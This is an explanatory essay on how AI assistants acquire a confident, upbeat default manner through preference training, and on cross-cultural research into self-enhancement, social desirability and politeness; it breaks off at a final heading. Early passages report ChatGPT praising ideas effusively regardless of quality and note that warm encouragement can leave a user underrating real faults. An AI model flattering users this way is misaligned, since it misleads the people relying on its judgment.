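# Whose idea of a good impression AI assistants learn to project

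## What a good impression is and how an assistant acquires a manner

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language, with a recognizable tone that comes across as confident, upbeat, composed and courteous. An assistant's default manner is the tone and self-presentation it shows when nobody has asked for a particular one. People in very different societies now encounter much the same manner, and researchers disagree about whose idea of a good impression it follows.

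Suppose someone asks for feedback on a weak business plan for a bakery, which leaves out the rent and assumes that every customer returns each week. One assistant replies that this is a great start, that the owner's love of baking shines through, and that the plan will be strong once it includes the rent and a realistic number of returning customers. Another replies that it may have misread the plan and knows little about bakeries, but that the owner might perhaps look again at the rent and at how often customers come back. Both replies name the same two faults. The encouraging one will sound familiar to users of ChatGPT. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up*, ChatGPT is effusive with everyone, however good or bad the idea.

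Which reply makes the better impression depends on who reads it. Schmid Mast, Frauendorfer and Popovic (2011), in *Self-promoting and modest job applicants in different cultures*, tested a similar question with 44 recruiters from Switzerland and 40 from Canada, all native French speakers. Each recruiter watched a video of an actor in a job interview. In one version he credited his successes to himself, spoke fluently and sat relaxed; in the other he presented the same facts but hedged, paused and fidgeted. Fradera (2011), in *When self-promoting won't help you get a job offer*, reports that the Canadians put their likelihood of hiring the self-promoter at 54% on average and the modest applicant at 21%, while the Swiss figures were 29% and 24%.

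The Swiss recruiters rated the modest man about the same as the Canadians did, but the confident man did not win them over, so they did not prefer modesty. The two groups had different standards even though they shared a language. The experiment is an imperfect guide to assistants because the confident version combined boasting with eye contact and fluent speech, and because an applicant who praises himself is doing something different from an assistant that praises a customer's plan.

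### Terms for describing a manner

Self-presentation is what a speaker does, knowingly or not, to shape how others see them. In everyday situations it tends to be automatic and effortless, as Bye et al. (2010) note in a study of job interviews. Applicants can use its tactics to present themselves honestly or falsely. Similarly, one can study how an AI assistant presents itself without deciding whether it intends anything, and a favorable presentation may be accurate.

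Social desirability bias is the tendency to describe oneself in ways the surrounding society approves of. In surveys, it leads people to overreport good conduct and underreport whatever others frown on. Psychologists distinguish two sources of this bias. Self-deceptive enhancement is a sincerely held but inflated view of one's own skills and qualities, while impression management is shading one's answers to appear to follow social norms. The amount of shading differs between countries. *Ethnic Minorities’ Impression Management in the Interview* cites a comparison in which Norwegian students, told to fake a good result, scored lower than American students on a "good impression" scale.

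Researchers usually describe personality as a whole with the Big Five, five broad traits that everyone has to some degree. Extraversion is being outgoing and energetic in company. Agreeableness is kindness and consideration. Conscientiousness is being dependable and orderly. Openness is curiosity, inventiveness and a taste for new ideas. Neuroticism is a proneness to worry and distress, and its opposite, calm, is called emotional stability. Researchers can score an assistant's text on these traits without assuming there is a person behind it. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), language models cannot have personalities as humans do, but their patterns of wording reproduce the effects of one.

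Agency and communion are coarser dimensions, but often more useful for judging impressions. Agency covers the qualities that help a person reach goals, such as being ambitious or capable. Communion covers those that establish and maintain relationships, such as being friendly or fair. These examples come from *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*. *Self-compassion* repeats another common summary of the two, "getting ahead" and "getting along".

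The encouraging reply to the bakery owner is high on both agency and communion, because it is sure of its own judgment and warm. The reserved reply is lower on agency because it disclaims expertise. It is less clear whether it is also lower on communion, since some readers will find it cold and others tactful. Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which shows liking and interest, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing. "Confident and encouraging" therefore describes two properties, and a culture could welcome one and dislike the other.

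### How training produces a manner

The classic training recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Current recipes have more steps, but the original steps still matter most for tone.

Developers first train a model to predict text. They take an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it assigns high probability to each next word, given the words before. The result is a base model in the strict sense, one trained only on text, and it continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of Meta's base models. Given a sentence to continue about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to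 the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar.

A model trained only to predict text has no default manner. It can write in many manners, from boastful to bashful, and associates them with different sorts of people. Some of those associations already resemble an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged the internal activity of finished assistants when they answered normally and when they played other characters, then took the difference between the two averages. They added this difference to the activity of versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B trained only to predict text. Asked to continue "I would describe myself as", both models produced more words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Gemma's self-descriptions also became less anxious, energetic and outgoing. The manner of a kind, composed professional thus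 seems to be available from the training text, but an assistant's exuberance probably needs another source, at least in Gemma's case.

Next, the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers to prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the model learns to use a particular voice in the assistant's turns. This stage can teach it the habits of whoever wrote the examples, such as whether to open with a compliment, how often to apologize, and how freely to admit doubt. Today, another model often writes the examples. Models such as GPT-4o generated most of the roughly one million examples used to train Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant that Lambert describes, so one company's style can pass into another developer's product.

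The ratings stage follows imitation. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees several answers to the same prompt and judges which is better. These recorded choices are called preference data. For InstructGPT, each rater ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Raters' taste in manners can directly influence these choices. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation. One answer tells the user to practice and stop overthinking, while another first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful. In Lambert's account, this stage gives assistants their warm and engaging answers. But raters can choose only among the answers in the candidate set, so if all of them are cheerful, raters cannot favor a reserved one.

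Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Even within that group, raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A form they used to assess finished answers included a box for "inappropriate for customer assistant", which suggests that everyone had a customer service role in mind.

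Nobody can rate every answer a model will ever give, so developers train a reward model, which assigns any answer a score in the raters' stead. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a rater picks answer $A$ over answer $B$, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' scores, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The rule follows from giving each answer a strength $\exp(r)$ and setting its probability of winning to its share of the combined strength. For $A$, that share is $\exp(r_A)/(\exp(r_A)+\exp(r_B))$, and dividing top and bottom by $\exp(r_A)$ gives the form above. Only the difference between the scores matters, so equal scores give even odds, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as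 probable as possible.

The rule has no term for who is judging. When most raters prefer the warm answer and a minority prefer the reserved one, the warm answer gets the higher score for everybody, and the minority's preference only narrows the gap between the two scores.

A reward model also has leanings that come from the language model developers build it on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten, the Llama-based models ranked words about agency higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about communion,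 or connection with others, higher.

The last stage is optimization. The assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant toward whatever scores well. In the idealized form that Christian and colleagues give, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a possible answer. $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that answer before optimization, $\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)$ its probability afterwards, and $r(x,y)$ its score from the reward model. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": one divides by a total so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. "Base" in this formula means the starting point of optimization, which in the InstructGPT recipe is the model already tuned on example answers. The number $\beta$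 sets the strength of the optimization. At zero nothing changes, and the larger it is, the more the scores outweigh the model's earlier habits. (Lambert and Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the penalty that holds the model near its starting point, so in their notation a larger $\beta$ means weaker optimization.)

Optimization multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by $\exp(\beta(r_A - r_B))$. If $\beta$ is large, a small but consistent scoring advantage can therefore make the warm answer near-universal, even though many raters chose the other one. The starting probability also matters, because a manner that the model almost never produced before will stay rare unless its score is very high.

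Raters are no longer the only source of the standard. A developer can also write down the traits it wants and train the model to show them, which Lambert calls character training. Anthropic did this with Claude 3, aiming for traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Amanda Askell of Anthropic said in an interview that the model invents user queries relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait, with no human data. The standard is then the company's written description, as a model interprets it. Developers can also add a system prompt, a standing instruction that users do not normally see. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that starts much earlier, inserting short first-person reflections by the future assistant into the documents from which a model first learns to predict text.

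Studies differ on how much of the early influence survives later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that later training removed most of the text's effect on three unpleasant traits, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. But the reward models studied by Christian and colleagues kept the leanings of their base models. Both findings can hold because developers train heavily against psychopathy but very little on whether love matters more than freedom. Later training could remove most of the early influence on an assistant's manner or leave it in place.

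### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of the default manner tend to treat three separate claims as one: that assistants present themselves favorably, that the standard they follow belongs to a particular culture, and that this standard serves some users badly. For example, *AI is changing more than your writing*, an April 2026 news article from USC Dornsife, moves within a page from AI setting the standard for what sounds polite, to the Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male outlook behind that standard, to the danger that everyone will start to sound alike. Each claim may be right, but none follows from the one before it.

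Researchers can measure whether assistants present themselves favorably by giving them personality questionnaires, or rating their ordinary answers, and comparing the results with those of people. A flattering profile would show that they do, but not whose standard they follow. People in a great many places approve of friendliness, so a friendly assistant could be following almost anybody's standard.

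To tie the standard to one culture, a researcher has to look at traits on which cultures disagree and see which side the assistant takes. The test needs measurement equivalence, meaning it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups or languages. Varying the language and the developer separately also helps. MIT Sloan, the business school, describes a study that did this by asking GPT, an American model, and ERNIE, a Chinese one, the same questions in English and in Chinese. Looking at the raters' nationalities would be a poor substitute because, according to USC Dornsife, companies employ raters from many countries but train them to apply standardized Western criteria.

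Much of the evidence that users are harmed is anecdotal. Asia Times describes an Indonesian who asked ChatGPT, in Bahasa Indonesia, how to handle a family dispute. The answer was fluent and its tone appropriate, but it advised putting one's own preferences first and, if need be, cutting relatives off. This is one person's complaint, and it concerns the advice rather than the manner. A study of manner would have to keep the advice constant, as the interview videos did with the applicant's record, and measure what users in several countries prefer, trust and act on. Those users may like a foreign manner. A manner that users know and like can also mislead them. A bakery owner who grew up with hearty encouragement, for example, can enjoy it and still come away thinking the rent is a minor concern.

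## How favorable self-description differs between cultures

People learn from those around them which good qualities to claim and how strongly to claim them. Psychologists study these self-descriptions with questionnaires. Some flattering claims are common almost everywhere, while others are more typical of particular societies.

### Claims to competence and claims to virtue

Nobody checks the answers people give on questionnaires about themselves. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, one of the most widely used tests of social desirability bias, works around this by including items about lapses that most people commit. Li and Reb (2008) discuss several of these items in *A Cross-Nations, Cross-Cultures, and Cross-Conditions Analysis*. Firmly denying that one has lost out on things through indecision raises the score for self-deceptive enhancement, and firmly denying "I sometimes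 drive faster than the speed limit" raises the score for impression management. A single denial may be true, but a long run of them suggests exaggeration. The test will also wrongly flag a few people who really are that decisive or law-abiding.

In *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity*, Bou Malham and Saucier (2016) describe self-deceptive enhancement as claiming to be a hero and impression management as claiming to be a saint. These are claims to competence and morality, respectively, which roughly match agency and communion. They also cite research on 12 languages that developed in isolation from one another. All 12 had plenty of words for competence and for morality, though not for each of the Big Five. People in very different societies can therefore probably recognize both ways of looking good.

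The evidence that cultures differ in what people claim about themselves is stronger than the evidence that they differ in how honestly people claim it. If shading one's answers takes effort, distraction should reduce it. Lalwani and Chiu (2008), in *Cognitive Load, Need For Closure, and Socially Desirable Responding*, report that it did so among collectivists, who put their group and its harmony first. Distraction left self-deceptive enhancement unchanged among individualists, who put independence and personal goals first. This fits the view that collectivists shade their answers deliberately while individualists believe theirs. But *Impression management in survey responding* (2011) concludes that individualists' efforts to give appropriate answers are easier to disrupt than collectivists' efforts. People can also raise their self-deceptive enhancement scores on purpose when researchers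 ask them to appear self-confident.

In the first of four studies in *What is the relation between cultural orientation and socially desirable responding?*, Lalwani, Shavitt and Johnson (2006) used these scales and found that Americans scored higher than Singaporeans on self-deceptive enhancement and lower on impression management. European Americans differed from Asian Americans in the same way. Each group flattered itself about different things, which challenges the common view that individualists are candid while collectivists shade the truth to keep relationships smooth. Zhang, Lalwani and colleagues (2004) give everyday examples in *What is the relation between culture and desirable responding?*: an individualist may exaggerate a talent for financial decisions, while a collectivist may understate how much he smokes or drinks.

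The other three studies measured people's outlooks directly rather than using nationality as a stand-in. They separated "horizontal" outlooks, which treat people as equals, from "vertical" ones, which accept hierarchy. Horizontal individualism, the wish to be self-reliant and distinct without necessarily outranking anyone, was associated with self-deceptive enhancement but not with impression management. Horizontal collectivism, a concern for good relations among equals, showed the opposite pattern. As Li and Reb explain the theory, vertical individualists care more about winning than about self-reliance, and little of the test concerns winning.

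The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than these correlations because it depends on measurement equivalence. Leaving random error aside, one can write a person's answer to an item as

$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the person's level of the trait, $\lambda$ is how strongly the trait moves the answer, and $\tau$ is where answers start before the trait has any influence. If two countries A and B share the same $\lambda$, their average answers differ by

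$$\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B = (\tau_A - \tau_B) + \lambda(\bar\theta_A - \bar\theta_B)$$

Only the last term is a difference in the trait. Psychologists can compare correlations across cultures if $\lambda$ is equal (metric equivalence). To compare averages, they also need $\tau$ to be equal (scalar equivalence).

Li and Reb tested the inventory on 166 American and 158 Singaporean students, all native English speakers, and found only weak support for its equivalence between the two countries. For example, most Singaporeans rely on public transport, so many can truthfully deny that they ever speed. That raises $\tau$ for the speeding item and makes Singaporeans look more concerned with appearances than they are. The results also do not always replicate elsewhere. Bou Malham and Saucier cite a comparison of Japanese and Canadian students that found no average difference on either scale.

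### Claiming virtues and denying faults

*Socially Desirable Responding* (He, van de Vijver and colleagues, 2015), a larger study, divided favorable self-description in another way. It surveyed 3,471 university students in 20 countries, who rated 15 statements simplified from an older test, the Marlowe–Crowne scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement with the nine flattering statements, such as "I help others in trouble", counted as enhancement, and disagreement with the six unflattering ones, such as "I gossip", counted as denial. The two tendencies were almost unrelated, so students who claimed many virtues were about as likely as others to admit faults.

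He and his colleagues then checked whether the test worked the same way in every country. They dropped Bulgaria, where the answers did not fall into the same two groups, perhaps because the students there came from a sports academy. They also dropped two unflattering statements, about hurting people's feelings and being irritated by requests for favors, because students with the same overall tendency to deny faults answered them differently depending on their country. The words for "hurt" and "irritated" may be stronger in some languages than in others.

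Differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variation in enhancement and 17% of the variation in denial. The average scores, again on a scale from 1 to 5, show the contrast:

| Country | Enhancement | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.27 | 1.98 |
| New Zealand | 3.95 | 2.05 |
| United States | 4.12 | 2.45 |
| China | 3.83 | 2.57 |
| Romania | 4.29 | 2.64 |
| Kenya | 4.06 | 3.01 |
| Togo | 4.00 | 3.22 |

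Across the 19 remaining countries, enhancement scores varied by less than half a point, from 3.83 in China, Greece and Italy to 4.29 in Romania. Denial scores varied by about a point and a quarter. Students in nearly every country described themselves as helpful, thoughtful and good at listening, but countries differed more in how readily students admitted to gossip, jealousy or doubts about their ability.

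Students denied more faults in poorer countries (the correlation with the UN's Human Development Index was −.60), while a country's individualism predicted neither tendency reliably. The differences therefore don't simply divide the West from the rest. Singapore's students denied fewer faults than those of any other country, which fits poorly with the theory that collectivists manage impressions more. The scales were short and rather unreliable, and university students in Togo are a small elite. Most of the variation was between people in the same country, so even the denial scores are a poor guide to any particular Togolese or New Zealander.

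### Desirable answers as knowledge of norms

Bou Malham and Saucier argue that social desirability bias, which researchers usually try to remove from their data, also contains information, because people can give the socially desirable answer only if they know what their society desires. They compare this to a comedian impersonating a famous person, who must have studied that person closely. Their argument would explain the old puzzle of why correcting personality scores for the bias tends to make them worse at predicting things like job performance, since the correction would remove real social knowledge along with the faking.

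One proposed measure of this knowledge is cultural normativity, the correlation between a person's answers to a whole questionnaire and the average answers of that person's group. A high correlation means the person's pattern of answers is typical of the group, however high or low the answers are overall. In samples from Argentina, Bulgaria and Finland, people's values did not in themselves predict their well-being, but sharing the values of those around them did.

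A typical answer can differ from an ideal one. Bou Malham and Saucier note that people may admire courage and saintliness and still think it bad form to claim them too loudly. Making a good impression therefore depends on knowing both which qualities a culture admires and how openly people there can claim them. The reserved bakery adviser and the encouraging one could agree entirely on what makes a good adviser and still follow different rules about showing it.

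Bou Malham and Saucier consider it unresolved whether the same qualities are desirable everywhere. People in many nations rank benevolence among their highest values and power among their lowest. Yet when researchers asked Mexicans to list desirable and undesirable behaviors, the lists overlapped little with those in the Balanced Inventory. Bou Malham and Saucier draw on the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade's suggestion that cultures differ less in their values than in what they count as an instance of a value. For example, everyone may approve of respect but disagree about whether a compliment shows it, depending on their norms of politeness.

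### Whether people everywhere overrate themselves

The longest dispute in this field is about self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in overly positive terms. Heine, Lehman, Markus and Kitayama argued in 1999 that this tendency is not universal and is weak or absent in East Asia. In 2003 Sedikides, Gaertner and Toguchi replied that everyone self-enhances, but on the qualities that matter to them. In their first study, Japanese participants rated themselves as better than average on collectivist traits but not on individualist ones, and Americans did the reverse.

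In *Where Is the Evidence for Pancultural Self-Enhancement?*, Heine (2005) conceded that people everywhere want to be good by the standards of their own culture. North Americans tend to pursue this by dwelling on their strengths, while East Asians more often work on their weaknesses and maintain face, their public self-image. The remaining disagreement was about whether people in all cultures use self-praise to pursue this goal.

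Heine also criticized the method of asking people to compare themselves with the average. People rate almost anything they single out as better than average, including a stranger chosen at random and, in one experiment, a randomly chosen fragrance. A Japanese student who rates herself above average may only be showing this general tendency. To remove this effect, Heine and a colleague had people compare themselves with one specific, anonymous person. Canadians still self-enhanced more on important traits, but Japanese participants no longer did.

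Heine and Hamamura (2007), in *In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement*, pooled the published comparisons of self-enhancement, or people's bias in their own favor. They measured each difference as $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). Across 91 comparisons of Westerners with East Asians, the average was $d = 0.84$. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Westerner self-enhances more than about 80% of East Asians. Westerners showed a strong bias in their own favor ($d = 0.87$), East Asians showed none on average ($d = -0.01$), and Asian Americans fell in between ($d = 0.52$). The result for Asian Americans suggests that living in a culture changes the habit.

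The gap appeared with every method except one, which measures how closely people associate themselves with positive words without asking them to describe themselves. East Asians may therefore feel as good about themselves as Westerners do but not say so. That possibility matters to psychologists studying what people privately feel, but it matters less for the study of manners, which are about what people say.

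In Heine and Renshaw's *Interjudge Agreement, Self-Enhancement, and Liking*, American and Japanese members of school clubs rated themselves and one another in groups of five, so that each self-rating could be compared with ratings by peers. The more desirable the trait, the more the Americans overrated themselves and the more the Japanese underrated themselves. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people praise themselves on the traits that matter to them.

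Sedikides and colleagues answered with their own meta-analyses, and Heine objected that their rules for including studies had left out contrary results. The two sides were still arguing over which studies counted in 2007, when *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?* was published. Some more recent support for the universalists comes from *On being better than average in values*, in which Elster, Bardi and colleagues found that people in the United States, China, Malaysia and Israel all thought they cared more than others did about the values they prized. But this study also had people compare themselves with people in general, so Heine's objection to such comparisons applies to it. On the evidence so far, East Asians describe themselves less favorably than Westerners, and the claim that they make up for it on the traits they value most depends heavily on one method.

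Most of these studies left out the rest of the world, so they do not show that self-praise is a Western habit. Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Enhancement in Latin America*, asked 201 Mexicans and 201 European Americans to rate themselves and an average member of their community on traits such as "reliable" and "friendly". On a seven-point scale, the Mexicans rated themselves 0.40 points above the average member and the European Americans 0.67. The Mexicans also rated both themselves and the average member higher than the European Americans did. In a later study in Ecuador, participants overrated themselves more after being reminded of their ties to others than after being reminded of their independence. European Americans did not show this difference. Salvador and colleagues suggest that Latin Americans exchange positive remarks to keep relationships warm, and that doing so also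 leads them to see themselves somewhat more positively.

East Asian countries also differ from one another. In *Self-enhancement mentality or cognitive preferences* (2025), a study of how people explain events, mainland Chinese and Singaporean participants resembled Westerners more than some of their East Asian neighbors did. The results supported different theories depending on whether people rated explanations on a scale or ranked them. DeJong's *Is narcissism just an American problem?* (2025) describes research by Michigan State University psychologists in which the United States was not among the top five countries for narcissism, a more extreme form of self-regard.

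### Extraversion and emotional stability

A cheerful, composed speaker comes across as extraverted and emotionally stable, two traits that need separate evidence. *Personality traits across countries* describes a survey of 27,965 people in 36 cultures, in which East Asian countries scored lower on average than northern European ones on extraversion and higher on neuroticism. Taken at face value, these results suggest that cheerfulness and composure are both more typical of northern Europe than of East Asia.

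One reason to distrust such averages is the reference-group effect. A woman in Seoul who is asked whether she is outgoing will probably compare herself with other Koreans, and a man in Oslo with other Norwegians. Suppose everyone reported only the difference between their own trait level, $\theta_i$, and their country's average, $\bar\theta$. A country's average report would then be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i - \bar\theta) = 0$$

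and every country would get the same score, however much their people really differed. In practice the effect is only partial, but it can shrink real differences or, when people in one country use a stricter yardstick than people in another, even reverse them.

People also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a rating scale, such as "strongly agree." Li and Reb cite research in which East Asians did so less than Americans. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* concludes that such habits may partly explain some puzzling national rankings on conscientiousness. But they cannot explain everything. *Assessing personality across 13 countries using the California Adult Q-Set* (2019) found much the same differences between countries as earlier surveys, even though it used a card-sorting task. In this task, people arrange descriptions from least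 to most like themselves, which gives them less freedom to favor one end of a scale.

The samples are another weakness. The survey of 36 cultures relied mainly on college students, and how students differ from the rest of the population may vary by country. *The geographic distribution of Big Five personality traits* (Schmitt, Allik and colleagues, 2007) covered 56 nations in 28 languages, but many of the national samples had fewer than 100 people, and some of the scales were unreliable.

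If national averages are sound, two surveys of the same countries should rank them similarly. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) collects the correlations between surveys. For extraversion they were modest but consistent, at .45 across 18 nations and .40 across 36. For neuroticism they were .44 and .20. Self-reports of extraversion agree better with ratings by acquaintances, with a correlation of .68 across 26 nations, but acquaintances use the same local standards as the people they rate. National differences in extraversion are thus somewhat better established than differences in neuroticism.

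Even a perfectly accurate average for a trait in each country would not show how much people there admire it. People in a mostly quiet country might admire talkativeness. *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports how desirable raters in 34 countries found a large set of personality descriptions. Few of the ratings were related to the cultural practices of the raters' societies, though ratings of cooperativeness were. This is the best reason to doubt that the appeal of any broad trait is specific to one culture, although countries could still differ for reasons that the measures of cultural practices miss.

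The evidence that distinguishes emotional stability from extraversion is less direct. An analysis cited by He and colleagues compared many countries' scores on a lie scale, a set of questions meant to detect answers that are too good to be true. Countries with higher lie scores also reported more emotional stability and less extraversion. If people adjust their answers to match what others around them admire, people in those countries seem to admire calm and care less about being outgoing. Those countries were also poorer and less individualistic, so other explanations are possible. But a similar pattern appears among individuals. According to Bou Malham and Saucier, people who give more desirable answers tend to be more emotionally stable, and those high in impression management are friendly but rarely dominant.

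The psychologist Jeanne Tsai studies ideal affect, meaning the feelings people would like to have. Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, compared European Americans, Asian Americans and Chinese people in Hong Kong, adjusting for how they actually felt. Both American groups valued excitement and other energetic feelings more than the Hong Kong Chinese did. The Hong Kong Chinese and the Asian Americans valued calm more than the European Americans did. Excitement is typical of extraverts, and calm is typical of emotionally stable people.

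Extraversion is therefore more likely to be culturally specific, especially its excited, assertive side rather than its friendliness. Composure is unlikely to be a distinctively Western ideal, since people in Hong Kong value calm more than European Americans do. An assistant's exuberance is more likely than its composure to reflect a particular culture's taste, though the Mexican results show that people outside the United States can be just as fond of a positive tone.

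## How polite speech differs between cultures, and how assistants are polite

The encouraging reply to the bakery owner opens with praise and the reserved one with an apology, but both soften the same bad news. Linguists study this kind of softening as politeness, and since the 1970s they have argued about whether people everywhere do it for the same reasons.

### Face and the weight of an act

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the best-known theory of politeness in 1978 and reissued it in 1987. It is based on the idea of face, or public self-image, which it divides into two kinds. Negative face is the wish to be left alone or, in the wording Chen quotes in *Chinese Politeness*, a person's wish "that his actions be unimpeded by others". Positive face is the wish for others to approve of what one wants.

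Many everyday acts threaten somebody's face. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it asks for time or effort, criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and an apology threatens the speaker's own. Telling the bakery owner that the plan leaves out the rent is mainly a threat to positive face, though sending the owner off to redo the sums threatens negative face as well. Brown and Levinson sorted the ways of handling such acts into five:

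| Strategy | What one might tell the bakery owner |
|---|---|
| Bald on record (no softening) | "You left out the rent." |
| Positive politeness | "Lovely plan! Let's add the rent and it'll be even better." |
| Negative politeness | "I may have missed it, but could you possibly check the rent?" |
| Off record (a hint) | "Shops on that street can't be cheap." |
| Avoiding the act | Nothing |

They expected speakers to move down this list as an act becomes weightier, and they defined the weight of an act $x$ as a sum:

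$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

$D$ is the social distance between the speaker $S$ and the hearer $H$, $P$ is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how big an imposition people in that culture consider the act. If each is scored from 1 to 5, asking a stranger for directions might score 4 + 1 + 1, and asking a sister for a large loan might score 1 + 1 + 4. Both total 6, so the theory predicts equally careful wording.

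Cultures can differ on all of these scores and still fit the theory. An assistant is a stranger to the bakery owner, but an opening like "Lovely plan!" treats the owner as a friend. Where people take social distance seriously, that could seem presumptuous.

### Objections from Japanese and Chinese

Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, questioned whether the theory's idea of face fits Japan. According to Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Matsumoto considered negative face alien to Japanese people. On this account, they see themselves more as members of a group than as independent individuals, and care more about smooth relations than about freedom of action.

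Matsumoto's evidence includes the sentence "today is Saturday", which a Japanese speaker can end with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, depending on the relationship with the listener. All three versions state the same fact, which threatens nobody's face, but the speaker still has to choose one. If polite forms exist to soften threats, almost every Japanese sentence must contain a threat, which is hard to believe. Matsumoto also pointed to *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a standard greeting on first meeting someone, which literally means "please treat me favorably". In Brown and Levinson's theory, a speaker shows deference by imposing less, but this greeting is deferential even though it imposes on the listener.

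Sachiko Ide made a related objection. She distinguished volition, in which a speaker picks a strategy such as a joke or a hedge to get a message accepted, from discernment (*wakimae*), in which a speaker uses the forms that rank and setting require. Someone saying "I'll go" in Japanese has to choose between the casual *iku*, the formal *ikimasu* and the humble *mairimasu*. Ide and her colleagues thought that speakers of all languages use both principles, but that discernment is more prominent in Japanese and volition in American English. She was less hostile to the original theory than Matsumoto was. Desagulier notes in *Quelles alternatives linguistiques à la théorie des faces ?* that Ide accepted the distinction between positive and negative face and added discernment to it.

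Pizziconi replies that Japanese speakers protect personal territory much as English speakers do. English speakers soften "John's plan is not good" to "I don't think John's plan is good". Japanese speakers can turn *kimi wa hashagi sugi da* ("you're overexcited") into a question, *kimi, hashagi sugi ja nai no* ("aren't you overexcited?"). Speakers who have to choose a form can also choose it strategically. In 1982 Ide herself described speakers who use honorifics to create temporary distance or to protect themselves from others. Pizziconi concludes that cultures differ in what counts as losing or gaining face and in how openly people must attend to it, but use much the same linguistic means. D'Andrade made a similar suggestion about values.

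The reply works well against the claim that negative face is alien to Japan, but less well for "today is Saturday", where there is nothing to soften. Matsumoto recognized a possible defence, that the wrong ending would offend and so the right one protects face. But this stretches face to cover any wish to behave appropriately. Pizziconi grants that Brown and Levinson paid too little attention to fixed norms. Some later work no longer treats the two accounts as rivals. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models a polite speaker as weighing what gets results against what the community expects.

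The Chinese objection to Brown and Levinson's theory concerns modesty. In the early 1990s Yueguo Gu responded to the theory with a set of politeness maxims for Chinese. *Is Self-Denigration Polite or Impolite in Modern Chinese Interpersonal Interaction?* lists seven of them, including tact, generosity and self-denigration. The self-denigration maxim asks speakers to lower themselves and raise the other person. For example, someone asking a stranger's name may ask for their "honorable surname", and an old-fashioned speaker would answer with "my humble surname". Brown and Levinson's theory mostly concerns what speakers do for the hearer's face, so it explains less about why speakers should lower their own. Chen proposes keeping the theory and adding a theory of "self-politeness", which covers the speaker's own face.

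Self-denigration is also changing. Kádár and Zhou (2020), in *Self-Denigration in 21st Century Chinese*, report that various historical forms survive but that speakers have invented many more new ones, especially online. An assistant taught the courtesies of an older textbook could therefore sound quaint to young Chinese users.

### Answering a compliment

When a colleague says, "Your presentation was excellent," agreeing is self-praise and disagreeing contradicts the colleague, so either answer breaks a rule of courtesy.

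When a colleague praises a presentation, an American might say, "Thank you, I'm glad you liked it." This supports the colleague's positive face by accepting their judgment, and shifts attention from the speaker's talent to the colleague's enjoyment. A traditional Chinese answer is *nǎli, nǎli*, literally "where, where?", as if asking where the excellent presentation was. In a 1993 study, Chen found that Brown and Levinson's theory explained how speakers of American English responded to compliments. The Chinese responses better fitted the linguist Geoffrey Leech's maxim of modesty, by which speakers minimize praise of themselves.

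A stock Japanese answer to a compliment, *iie, mada mada desu*, means roughly "no, I still have a long way to go". It is as modest as the Chinese one, but the speaker also has to choose the right ending. *Desu* suits a colleague, while *da yo* is more natural with a close friend. A modest reply can still be rude if the ending is wrong. Plenty of people in China and Japan simply say thank you instead.

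In English, listeners normally agree with an opinion that someone offers, but when people run themselves down, the polite response is to disagree. Chen repeats an example from the conversation researcher Anita Pomerantz, in which one speaker says "I'm so dumb I don't even know it" and the other protests. When the reserved bakery assistant says it knows little about bakeries, an English-speaking owner who came for business advice is in the slightly odd position of being politely expected to reassure it.

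### A model of tactful speech

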